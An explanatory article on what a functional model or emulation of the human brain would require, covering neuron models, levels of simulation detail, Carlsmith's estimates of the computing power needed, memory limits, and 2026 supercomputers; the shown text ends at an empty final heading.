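# Building a functional model of the human brain, and why it is harder than estimating the brain's computing power

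## What is a functional model of a brain?

A functional model of a brain is a computer model that specifies how each part of the brain affects the others, precisely enough for a machine to compute the brain's activity from the signals that reach it. Neuroscientists want one to run experiments on, and clinicians hope to test treatments on it before giving them to patients. Nobody has built a complete one for any animal. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, noted that none existed even for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons and whose wiring diagram has been available since 1986. No existing model has all four of the features that Schons's more recent *Building Brains on a Computer* lists as necessary for any viable brain model: a wiring diagram, some of the non-neuronal cells and hormones, accurate neural activity,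 and wiring that changes with use.

We lack a functional model of the brain mostly because we don't know what a computer would have to compute. Computing power is a less obvious obstacle. Carlsmith collected estimates of the hardware needed to match the brain, as part of an effort to forecast AI, and the estimates that seemed most plausible were within reach of machines that existed in 2020.

### Neurons and synapses

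The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons and roughly as many other cells. Neurons specialise in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. A neuron receives most of its signals through branches called dendrites and sends signals along a single long fibre, the axon, which splits at its far end to reach many other cells.

Pumps in the membrane that encloses a neuron keep the concentrations of ions (charged atoms such as sodium and potassium) different inside and outside the cell. This difference produces a voltage across the membrane, called the membrane potential. Incoming signals raise or lower this potential. If it rises past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This jump, called an action potential or spike, travels down the axon.

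An axon's endings meet other cells at synapses. At a typical synapse, a narrow gap separates the two cells. An arriving spike lets calcium into the axon ending, which triggers the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter. The neurotransmitter crosses the gap and binds to receptors on the receiving neuron. The receptors open ion channels, which shifts the neuron's membrane potential. An excitatory synapse pushes the potential towards the threshold, and an inhibitory one pushes it away. Modellers usually reduce this sequence to one number, the synaptic weight, which is the expected size and sign of one spike's effect on the receiving cell. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and neuroscientists call these changes synaptic plasticity.

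Most of the synapse counts used in the estimates Carlsmith reviewed lie between 10^14 and 10^15, which is an average of very roughly 1,000 to 12,000 synapses per neuron. For comparison, a larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons, an adult fruit fly about 140,000 and a mouse about 70 million.

The biology described so far is settled, but it leaves out some of what happens in a brain. Neurons also release chemicals that drift past the synapse and alter whole groups of cells, some pairs of neurons exchange current directly through channels called gap junctions, and non-neuronal cells called glia may take part in processing. Researchers don't yet know how much of this a model needs to include.

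### State, rules and parameters

Any model of such a system consists of state variables, update rules and parameters. State variables are the quantities that change from moment to moment, such as each neuron's membrane potential. Update rules are equations that calculate the next state from the present state and input. Parameters are the numbers in those equations that stay fixed or change slowly, and they differ from one cell or synapse to another.

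The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron shows all of this in one line. The French physiologist Louis Lapicque proposed the basic idea in 1907, long before anyone understood the electrical workings of the cell. It treats the membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, with a slow leak:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − E) + R × I

V is the membrane potential, and dV/dt is its rate of change. E is the resting potential, the value to which V returns when there is no input. I is the current flowing into the cell, and R is the membrane's electrical resistance, so R × I is the voltage shift that a steady current would eventually produce. The time constant τ (tau) sets how quickly V responds to input and how quickly it returns to rest afterward. The term −(V − E) is the leak, which drives V back toward E more strongly the further V is from it.

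The equation alone never produces a spike, so the model needs a second rule. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike, resets V to a fixed value and holds it there for a short refractory period. The model does not reproduce the spike's shape. The online textbook chapter *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, from *Neuronal Dynamics*, explains that a neuron's spikes all look roughly alike, so only their presence and timing can carry information.

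A teaching exercise by Gu, Li and colleagues, *The Leaky Integrate-and-Fire (LIF) Neuron Model*, supplies typical values. The resting and reset potentials are both −75 millivolts (mV), the threshold is −55 mV, τ is 10 milliseconds (ms), the refractory period is 2 ms, and the resistance works out at 100 megaohms. Suppose a steady current of 300 picoamperes (trillionths of an ampere) enters the cell. Then R × I is 30 mV. To run the model, a computer works out the right-hand side of the equation, multiplies it by the length of the time step divided by τ, and adds the result to V. With steps of 1 ms that fraction is one tenth. (The exercise itself uses finer steps, of 0.1 ms.)

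| Time (ms) | V (mV) | −(V − E) + R × I (mV) | Change over the next 1 ms (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −75.0 | 30.0 | +3.0 |
| 1 | −72.0 | 27.0 | +2.7 |
| 2 | −69.3 | 24.3 | +2.4 |
| 3 | −66.9 | 21.9 | +2.2 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | −55.5 | 10.5 | +1.0 |
| 11 | −54.4 | above threshold | spike, then reset to −75 |

V rises more slowly as it gets higher because the leak grows. After each spike, the model holds V at −75 mV for 2 ms and then lets it rise again, so the neuron spikes every 13 ms, or about 77 times a second. A current of 100 picoamperes would raise V only to −65 mV, so the neuron would never spike.

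In a network, the current comes from other neurons, and the synaptic weights determine how much each arriving spike raises V. If each spike raises V by 1 mV, twenty spikes arriving together would bring a resting cell to its threshold. If they arrived 10 ms apart, V would never get more than about 1.6 mV above rest, because nearly two thirds of each rise leaks away before the next spike arrives. So even this very simple neuron is sensitive to the timing of spikes as well as their number.

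The cell in the example has six parameters, plus at least one weight for every synapse. Schons puts an "uncomplicated" digital neuron at 100 to 10,000 parameters, while more detailed models often have millions. Writing the equations is easier than finding the parameter values, which have to come from measurements of real tissue.

The model simplifies the neuron by treating it as a single point without dendrites and adding its inputs linearly. Its voltage also changes much more slowly near the threshold than a real neuron's does, as Gu and colleagues point out.

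### Matching the task, the output or the mechanism

"Reproducing a brain on a computer" can refer to any of three goals, and evidence that one is achievable does not necessarily apply to the others.

The least constrained kind of model is what Carlsmith calls a task-functional model, which performs the tasks a generic human brain can perform, by whatever means. The tasks are relations between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, or reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and producing a competent review within a week. Carlsmith compares estimating how much computing this takes to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge may be made of steel. The old bridge is evidence about how much material would be enough, but not about the least that would do, and the builders don't have to copy its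 design. Despite the name, a task-functional model need not be a functional model of the brain, since none of its parts has to correspond to any part of a brain.

A simulation, in the strict sense, matches the outputs of a particular system, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. The distinction comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. To state it mathematically, suppose a system has a state x, a rule f that updates the state at every step from the input and the previous state, and a rule g that turns the state into an output. A model with its own state and rules simulates the system if the same inputs give the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the system if, in addition, its update rule is the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

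For example, a program containing only the instruction "at 300 picoamperes, emit a spike every 13 ms" would perfectly match the output of the neuron in the table at that current, but it couldn't predict the output if the current fluctuated. The equation would still work without modification, because it tracks the quantity that causes the spikes.

The definition is too demanding if applied strictly. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a system of only three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny initial differences between the model and the original grow until the two behave differently. Brains also function despite being noisy. The roadmap therefore suggests a softer standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. A good emulation would then behave as the original might have, without reproducing its every spike.

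Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a diary. A large language model trained on everything one person wrote in a diary could learn to imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the stored trace of the event or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so a great many different brains could have written the same pages.

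This thought experiment holds even if language models are not prone to making things up. A model that answered "I don't know" would still lack the memory. More diaries would narrow the range of possible authors, but not necessarily to one.

Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. Many writers call any running computer model a "simulation", even one that copies a good deal of real anatomy. Schons is not consistent either. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* calls large language models "widely successful brain simulation models", while *Building Brains on a Computer* denies that they are brain simulators because their architecture differs from the brain's. The disagreement is only about a word, but readers can learn little from a headline about a "simulated brain" unless they know what the model was required to match.

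An emulation can be built without understanding the brain as a whole. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that it needs only a database of the brain's parts, with their properties and connections, and the local rules for how each part responds to its neighbours. If the database and rules are right, the larger phenomena should appear even if the builders can't explain them. They concede that the builders still need some understanding to know which data matter and to test the result.

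### The ladder of detail

To say that a model has "the same internal causes" as a brain, we must specify the level of detail at which they are the same. The neuroscientist John Fiala proposed a set of levels at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, and the roadmap adapted it. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds finer detail.

| Level | What the model represents |
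|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Each brain area as one functional unit, with links between areas |
| 3. Analog network population | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Firing properties, firing states and changing synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
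| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8–9. Protein complexes | How proteins assemble, and where they sit in the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a level 4 model. Compartmental models are at level 5. They divide each neuron into many connected pieces, each with its own voltage and ion channels, so a distant branch of a dendrite can behave differently from the cell body.

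A more detailed model takes far more computing, but a less detailed one requires more understanding of what the brain's parts do. Building a model at level 2 would require knowing what each brain area computes, which nobody knows for most of the brain. A model at level 10 would need only well-understood mechanics, but it would also need more data on the positions of molecules than anyone could collect. The middle levels are attractive because the theory and data they require might both be within reach.

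Whether a model can stop at an intermediate level of detail depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that the details below some level don't matter for what happens above it. Physicists can predict the light of a laser without following every atom, and a programmer can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring its currents. Turbulent fluids allow no such shortcut, because small eddies keep altering large ones. The roadmap assumes that the brain has at least one level where this separation holds, and it accepts that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without one. It also cites a finding that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decisions. That seems to count against modelling only averages over large groups of neurons, but it leaves open whether anything inside the neuron has to be modelled in detail.

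In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two participants hoped a more abstract level would be enough, and two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. This is weak evidence because the participants had come to a workshop on emulating brains, and Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects.

### What counts as a minimal emulation

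Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues tried to draw a line that a model must cross before anyone calls it an emulation at all. The website edition of their work, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets out the criteria for a "minimal brain emulation":

- it covers approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- an accurate connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which at the level of single synapses, constrains its wiring;
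- it represents the diversity of cell types;
- its neurons are at least point neurons, the class to which the leaky integrate-and-fire model belongs;
- it runs at the timescale of neuronal spiking.

The two editions give different thresholds for "approximately all". The September 2025 text of Zanichelli and colleagues sets the threshold for "whole brain" at 90% of neurons, in the context of recording. The website edition requires at least 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Under the 90% rule, a model of a human brain could omit 8.6 billion neurons. Because a count doesn't specify where the missing neurons are, the model could lack an entire small structure and still pass. The condition on volume makes that harder, though a structure smaller than a twentieth of the brain could still be missing.

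The list is deliberately undemanding in other respects, and does not require plasticity, hormones, glia or a body. A model can also meet it without being accurate, because Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, measured by how well the model's predictions match the living animal. Schons's guide sets a stricter working standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation, which requires compartmental neurons, non-neuronal cells, the full growth and pruning of connections, interacting chemical modulators and a virtual body. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* uses a behavioural standard instead. The simulated worm should react as the real worm would when someone pokes it or shines a light on it, and it should keep acting like a worm over time without accumulating errors. A model could satisfy every item on the minimal list and still fail this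 behavioural test within seconds.

### A typical brain and a particular one

None of these standards specifies whose brain the model represents. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of humans, from an individual emulation, whose activity resembles that of one particular brain more than that of any other. An individual emulation would keep most of that person's memories and skills. For an animal, the roadmap's criterion is that somebody who knew the animal should be able to recognise its emulation.

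The two goals call for different data. Builders of a generic model can, in principle, combine measurements from many brains, taking the wiring from one and the properties of a cell type from others. An individual's memories presumably lie in details that differ between people, such as the strengths of particular synapses, so those details have to be measured in that person's brain. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides the work the same way, into a general functional model and a scan of a specific brain, and argues that each is useless without the other. That is true for copying a person, but a scientist who only wanted to know how human brains work in general could still learn a great deal from a generic functional model alone.

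A more demanding version of the individual goal is the "digital twin", a model of one living person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. Ruohan Zhang and colleagues reviewed the prospects in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering* in 2026. According to *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, the University of Warwick's summary of the review, a twin's achievable fidelity depends more on the resolution, completeness and frequency of the measurements than on the number of neurons a computer can simulate. A single scan, however detailed, would go out of date as the person learned, aged or fell ill.

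## How much computing would it take to run one?

Published estimates of the computing power needed to match or model a human brain range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. They differ mostly because researchers assume very different amounts of biological detail. Most estimates now use FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. A floating point operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation.

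Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the 2020 report and used four estimation methods. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, with an under 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Both judgements assume the right software, which "may be very hard to create".

These conclusions are about a task-functional model. A model that also had to reproduce the brain's internal activity might need more.

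### Counting the signals between cells

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modelling the brain's own mechanisms. It rests on the idea that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore ignore everything else in the cell. Most of the signals are spikes arriving at synapses, so the sum starts there:

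- 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 arriving spikes per second
- 10^13 to 10^15 arriving spikes per second × 1 to 100 operations per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The firing rate is lower than in many earlier estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith bases it mainly on the brain's energy supply. Lennie calculated in 2003 that the brain has enough energy for neurons in the cortex, its folded outer layer, to average only 0.16 spikes per second, and that 1.8 per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The experts Carlsmith interviewed tended to use 1 to 10 spikes per second. If 10 is right, the top of the range rises to 10^18 FLOP/s.

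The figure of one operation per spike comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which each arriving spike requires a single addition, of the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's membrane potential. Real ion channels take time to open and close, so the signal rises and falls gradually, and in 2010 Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations per spike to model this. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers those operations and leaves some margin for other processes that might matter. Nobody has measured how large that margin should be, yet the hundredfold gap between the lower and upper figures accounts for two of the four powers of ten in the final range.

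Learning increases the computing required, because synaptic weights change with experience. Common rules for updating a weight take perhaps 3 to 5 operations per update, and the training method behind most modern AI roughly doubles the computing needed to run a fixed network. Several experts favoured a factor of about two for the brain as well. Slower changes need less computing. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines (the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit) appeared or disappeared over two weeks, so a computer would rarely have to model such an event. Researchers don't agree on how the brain learns, and Carlsmith calls learning a significant source of uncertainty.

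The estimates include no large separate allowance for computing neuromodulators, glia or gap junctions. In his summary of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith explains that, compared with spikes, each is slower, less precise in space, no more common, or less clearly relevant to the brain's tasks. A mechanism can still be essential to a working model even if it adds little to the computing required.

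### The cost of the neuron model

A model must also work out when each neuron fires, which takes roughly as many updates as the synapses do. The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, but the sum above counts a synapse only when a spike arrives, once every 1 to 10 seconds, whereas most programs update a neuron's voltage at least 1,000 times a second.

The total then depends on the neuron model. The table uses Carlsmith's figures and the report's round number of 10^11 neurons.

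| Neuron model | Operations | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 per 10 ms | 10^2 | 10^13 |
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 to 13 per ms | about 10^4 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 120 per 0.1 ms | about 10^6 | about 10^17 |
| Deep network imitating one cortical neuron | about 10^7 per ms | about 10^10 | about 10^21 |
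| Detailed compartmental model of that neuron | perhaps 10^10 per ms | perhaps 10^13 | perhaps 10^24 |

The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates the flow of sodium and potassium through a neuron's membrane, whereas the integrate-and-fire model only checks whether a threshold has been reached. Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin-Huxley model more detailed than the brain's tasks require, and uses the 10^17 FLOP/s needed to run it as his high-end estimate for firing.

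The deep network is a seven-layer artificial neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained in 2020 to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical cell. If every neuron needed such a network, running a model of the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that a brain model would need a lot of computing, because a more thorough search might find a smaller network that could do the same job. The network also had to predict the cell's exact voltage, which may not matter to other cells.

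Much of that computing reflects what happens in the dendrites, but there is an argument that dendrites shouldn't take much computing to model. A point neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function, such as a threshold, takes 1,010 operations, counting one per addition and ten for the function. If the dendrites are divided into ten branches, and each sums 100 inputs and applies its own function before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. Because a dendrite is a tree, it can't have more branches than inputs, so even the extreme case multiplies the number of operations by little more than ten.

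The argument is weaker when the program updates synapses only as spikes arrive. If it must still recompute every branch every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, 100 to 1,000 branches per neuron could multiply the computing required by 100 to 1,000.

The figures in the table come mostly from a 2004 comparison by Izhikevich, which Carlsmith did not verify. More recently, Zanichelli and colleagues gave 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for an integrate-and-fire neuron and from a few hundred to well over a thousand for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. These estimates agree with the table to within a power of ten. The computing required also depends on the length of the time step. Some networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise correctly only with steps of about 0.001 ms, a thousand times shorter than the usual 1 ms.

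Many simulation programs also update every synapse at every time step, even when no spike has arrived. With 1 ms steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of arriving spikes. At one operation per update, the total is 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, and at 100 operations it is 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s. With 0.1 ms steps, all of these figures are ten times higher.

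An event-driven program avoids most of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If a quantity at the synapse decays predictably between spikes, the program can calculate all the decay at once when the next spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven synapses reduce the computing a whole-brain model needs by several orders of magnitude, even if the program still updates the neurons at every step. The saving is smaller in dense networks that spike a lot, because tracking the events also takes computing.

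### Estimates that don't count mechanisms

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up. Moravec estimated in 1988 that a computer could do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, with 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, energy use, or the number of cells or synapses. That gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

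Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light, so his starting figure is probably too low. Deep networks that predict the retina's output more accurately need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But these networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

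Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10^9 operations to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle case supposes that human-level recognition would take 100 times as much computing, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that it uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons. Dividing 10^12 by that share of neurons gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other guesses for the computing required and the share of neurons give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the guesses "very made-up", and it is hard to see how anyone could test them at present.

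The limit method is an attempt to derive an upper bound from physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. An ideal computer with the same power supply could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, or about 10^21 if each erased eight. The figure would be about 10^19 with the multiplier circuits in present chips.

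This would be a firm ceiling only if the number of operations needed to copy the brain's work never exceeded the number of bits the brain erases. In theory, a machine can do very complicated calculations while erasing almost no bits, so the principle alone doesn't rule out a higher requirement. Carlsmith still thinks a higher requirement is unlikely, partly because several experts were confident that the brain operates far below this limit.

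Researchers using the communication method estimate how fast the brain moves information, then work out how much arithmetic a computer that moves information at a similar rate usually performs. The research project AI Impacts used a standard test that measures how many links of a random network a machine can follow per second. Counting each spike at a synapse as one link, it estimated 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second for the brain. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they could follow per second, which implies 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

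Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, reached a much lower figure by the same general method. He judged that the brain's communication capacity was no better than that of a single V100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith vetted neither calculation. Both depend on the assumption that the brain balances communication and arithmetic as engineers do in computers, and there is no obvious reason it should.

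Many results from the four methods fall between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The links AI Impacts counts are spikes at synapses, so its estimate depends on the same synapse numbers and firing rates as the mechanistic sum. The visual cortex estimates could take almost any value with different guesses.

The mechanistic range may itself be too high. Applying the same method to a computer chip, by counting its parts and how often they switch, would overestimate the useful arithmetic the chip can do. The brain may have similar overheads, since many neurons duplicate each other's signals and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith found these arguments more persuasive than those for larger numbers. But they apply mainly to a program that only has to match the brain's abilities, because a model of the brain itself also has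 to reproduce the duplicated signals.

### Why the older estimates span 28 powers of ten

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a separate estimate for each level of detail. According to Carlsmith, the lowest was 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of average activity in groups of neurons, and the highest was 10^43 FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. Each estimate is roughly the number of things the model tracks, multiplied by the number of operations each needs per step and the number of steps per second. A more detailed model has more things to track, and it usually needs more steps per second because those things change faster.

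Modeling single molecules would take 10^43 FLOP/s, compared with 10^27 FLOP/s for modeling the states of protein complexes. That difference accounts for 16 of the 28 powers of ten. Programs that simulate individual atoms typically cover only picoseconds to nanoseconds of activity, or a few microseconds on very powerful machines. The events that matter to a neuron, such as an ion channel opening, often take milliseconds or longer.

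All these figures are rough. For a spiking network, the roadmap's method gives 10^15 simulated entities × 10 operations each × 10^3 steps per second, or 10^19 FLOP/s, but its table lists 10^18. For a molecular-level simulation, the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s in 2018, less than a ten-trillionth of the roadmap's figure. Zanichelli and colleagues quote the roadmap's range as 10^15 to 10^30, which leaves out the simulation of single molecules.

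The levels of detail favoured at the roadmap's workshop, from spiking networks to metabolism, still require anywhere from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a ten-million-fold range.

### Memory and moving data

A computer running a brain model also has to store the current state of every neuron and synapse, and memory is a tighter constraint than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in a mouse model needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The lower figures are for point neurons and the higher ones for neurons with five compartments. The table multiplies these figures by the number of neurons in each brain, assuming that a human neuron needs as much computing power and memory as a mouse neuron. It also includes El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, for comparison.

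| | Arithmetic (FLOP/s) | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain, 70 million neurons | 2 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 | 1 to 2 terabytes |
| Human brain, 86 billion neurons | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes |
| El Capitan | 1.8 × 10^18 | 5.4 petabytes |

A single Blackwell Ultra, an Nvidia GPU, can do the arithmetic for the mouse brain model, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, and holding the model would take four to eight GPUs. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so around 1,200 of these GPUs should be enough for the arithmetic, but the memory would take about 4,500 to 9,000. On the supercomputer El Capitan, the human model would use 1% to 19% of the machine's arithmetic capacity and 24% to 48% of its memory.

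The human memory figure is easy to check. Storing one 32-bit number for each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses takes 0.4 to 4 petabytes, before counting the neurons. The arithmetic figures seem too low to include updating every synapse at every step. With steps of 0.1 ms, even 1,000 synapses per neuron would require 10 million updates a second for each neuron. The figures are best read as the amount of arithmetic an efficient program would need.

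The machine needs fast access to its memory as well as enough of it, because its arithmetic units sit idle when data arrive late. Updating a synapse takes only a few operations, but the processor must first fetch the synapse's state from memory and then write the result back. Spikes must also travel between chips, since no single chip can hold a model of a large brain.

This imbalance has been growing for decades. Peak arithmetic speed has improved about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory) and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. Over twenty years, those rates compound to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. Memory size has also lagged. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the arithmetic speed of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

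Large simulations have run into these limits. Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights of one brain model, so the program had to regenerate the model's anatomy at every time step. In 2020 Cremonesi and colleagues analysed neuron models ranging from simple point neurons to ones with many compartments, and found that the main bottlenecks for all of them were memory bandwidth and delays in the links between machines.

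This work focuses less on the FLOP/s figures that Carlsmith collected. Carlsmith deliberately assumed that a computer would have enough memory and communication to keep its arithmetic units busy, and warned that the estimates therefore couldn't be used to determine which actual machines would be adequate.

Zanichelli and colleagues' figures omit neuromodulators, glia and long-term plasticity, so the modelled brain couldn't form new lasting memories. The figures assume five compartments per neuron, which may be too few, and a model with hundreds would need proportionally more arithmetic and storage. They also exclude the computing needed to fit a model to experimental data before it runs, for which Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable general estimate.

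### The machines of 2026

LineShine, in Shenzhen, is the fastest computer on the November 2026 TOP500 list of supercomputers. It reached 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on Linpack, the test that determines the ranking, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). El Capitan came second with 1.809 × 10^18 (翁, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, 2026), and three other machines also passed 10^18. All five are at least ten times faster than 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

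Linpack overstates how well these machines would run a brain model, because its orderly calculations keep the processors busy. Another test, HPCG, depends much more on memory and communication. LineShine has the world's best HPCG score, 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 1% of its Linpack speed. That is slightly below the lowest human figure in the table above and about a sixteenth of the highest. The comparison is approximate, since both tests use 64-bit numbers while Zanichelli and colleagues assume faster 16-bit arithmetic, and no standard test moves data exactly as a brain model would.

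The largest AI clusters have more arithmetic power than any of these supercomputers, though most don't appear on the TOP500 list. Shilov (2026) reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that AI data centres are taking up new hardware while the list has its fewest new systems in 33 years. xAI built its Colossus cluster with 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which give it a theoretical peak of about 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues think a machine with roughly that much computing power could run a human brain model with five-compartment neurons, even if it updated every synapse at every step, provided that the links between chips were fast enough.

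The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI hardware is now equivalent to more than 15 million H100 chips. Each H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the combined peak is around 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, well above the 10^21 that Carlsmith thought unlikely to be necessary. But the hardware is spread over many data centres, and the links between sites are far slower than those inside one, so no single brain model could make good use of it all.

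## Why does a hardware estimate say so little about whether a brain can be reproduced?

A hardware estimate needs only averages, whereas a working model needs the individual values behind them. Carlsmith estimated 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s by multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate and the number of operations per arriving spike. Someone could know all three numbers exactly without knowing which two neurons a given synapse connects, how strong it is, or whether it excites or inhibits.

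Suppose a neuron spikes when its voltage rises 20 mV above rest. It has two synapses from cells that respond to food, with weights of +12 mV each, and two from cells that respond to danger, with weights of −12 mV each. When both food cells fire together, the voltage rises by 24 mV and the neuron spikes. When the danger cells fire, it stays silent. If we swap the weights, the neuron spikes in response to danger instead of food, but the number of synapses, the average weight and the operations per spike stay the same.

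Shuffling all the weights in a brain model would do this kind of damage everywhere at once. A program that updates every synapse at every step would need exactly as many FLOP/s afterwards, and the model would almost certainly do nothing useful. (An event-driven program's FLOP/s would change if the shuffled network fired more or less often.)

### How much the averages leave out

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, roughly estimate how much information one synapse's strength holds. They reconstructed a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, from electron microscope images and looked for places where one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. The two synapses in such a pair have the same history of activity, so if experience sets their strength, they should be equally strong. Any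 difference between them indicates how imprecisely their strength is set.

The size of a dendritic spine correlates closely with the strength of its synapse. Spines in the block differed up to 60-fold in volume, but within a pair the typical spread was only about 8% of the average. At that spread, the full range fits about 26 sizes that an ideal observer could tell apart 69% of the time. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log2(26) = 4.7 bits. For 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the total is roughly 60 to 600 terabytes.

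This is a loose estimate for a human brain because it comes from 17 pairs of spines in one brain region in three rats, and it covers only the strengths of synapses. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* also counts a synapse's location as information, with log2(N) bits for a synapse that could have formed on any of N targets. If N were all 86 billion neurons, each location would take 36 bits, nearly eight times as much as the strength. The true figure is lower because real axons reach far fewer cells.

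Storing these values is feasible, since El Capitan's memory could hold 600 terabytes nine times over. But someone first has to measure the values or infer them from other measurements. Regenerating the anatomy at every time step, as Izhikevich did, works only for anatomy that a program generated in the first place.

A generic brain model might need far fewer measurements than a model of a specific person's brain, if simple rules determine many of the values. The human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, and a brain grows from it. But nobody knows the rules of development well enough to grow a brain model the same way, and the result would still lack everything a brain learns from experience.

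### Counting bricks

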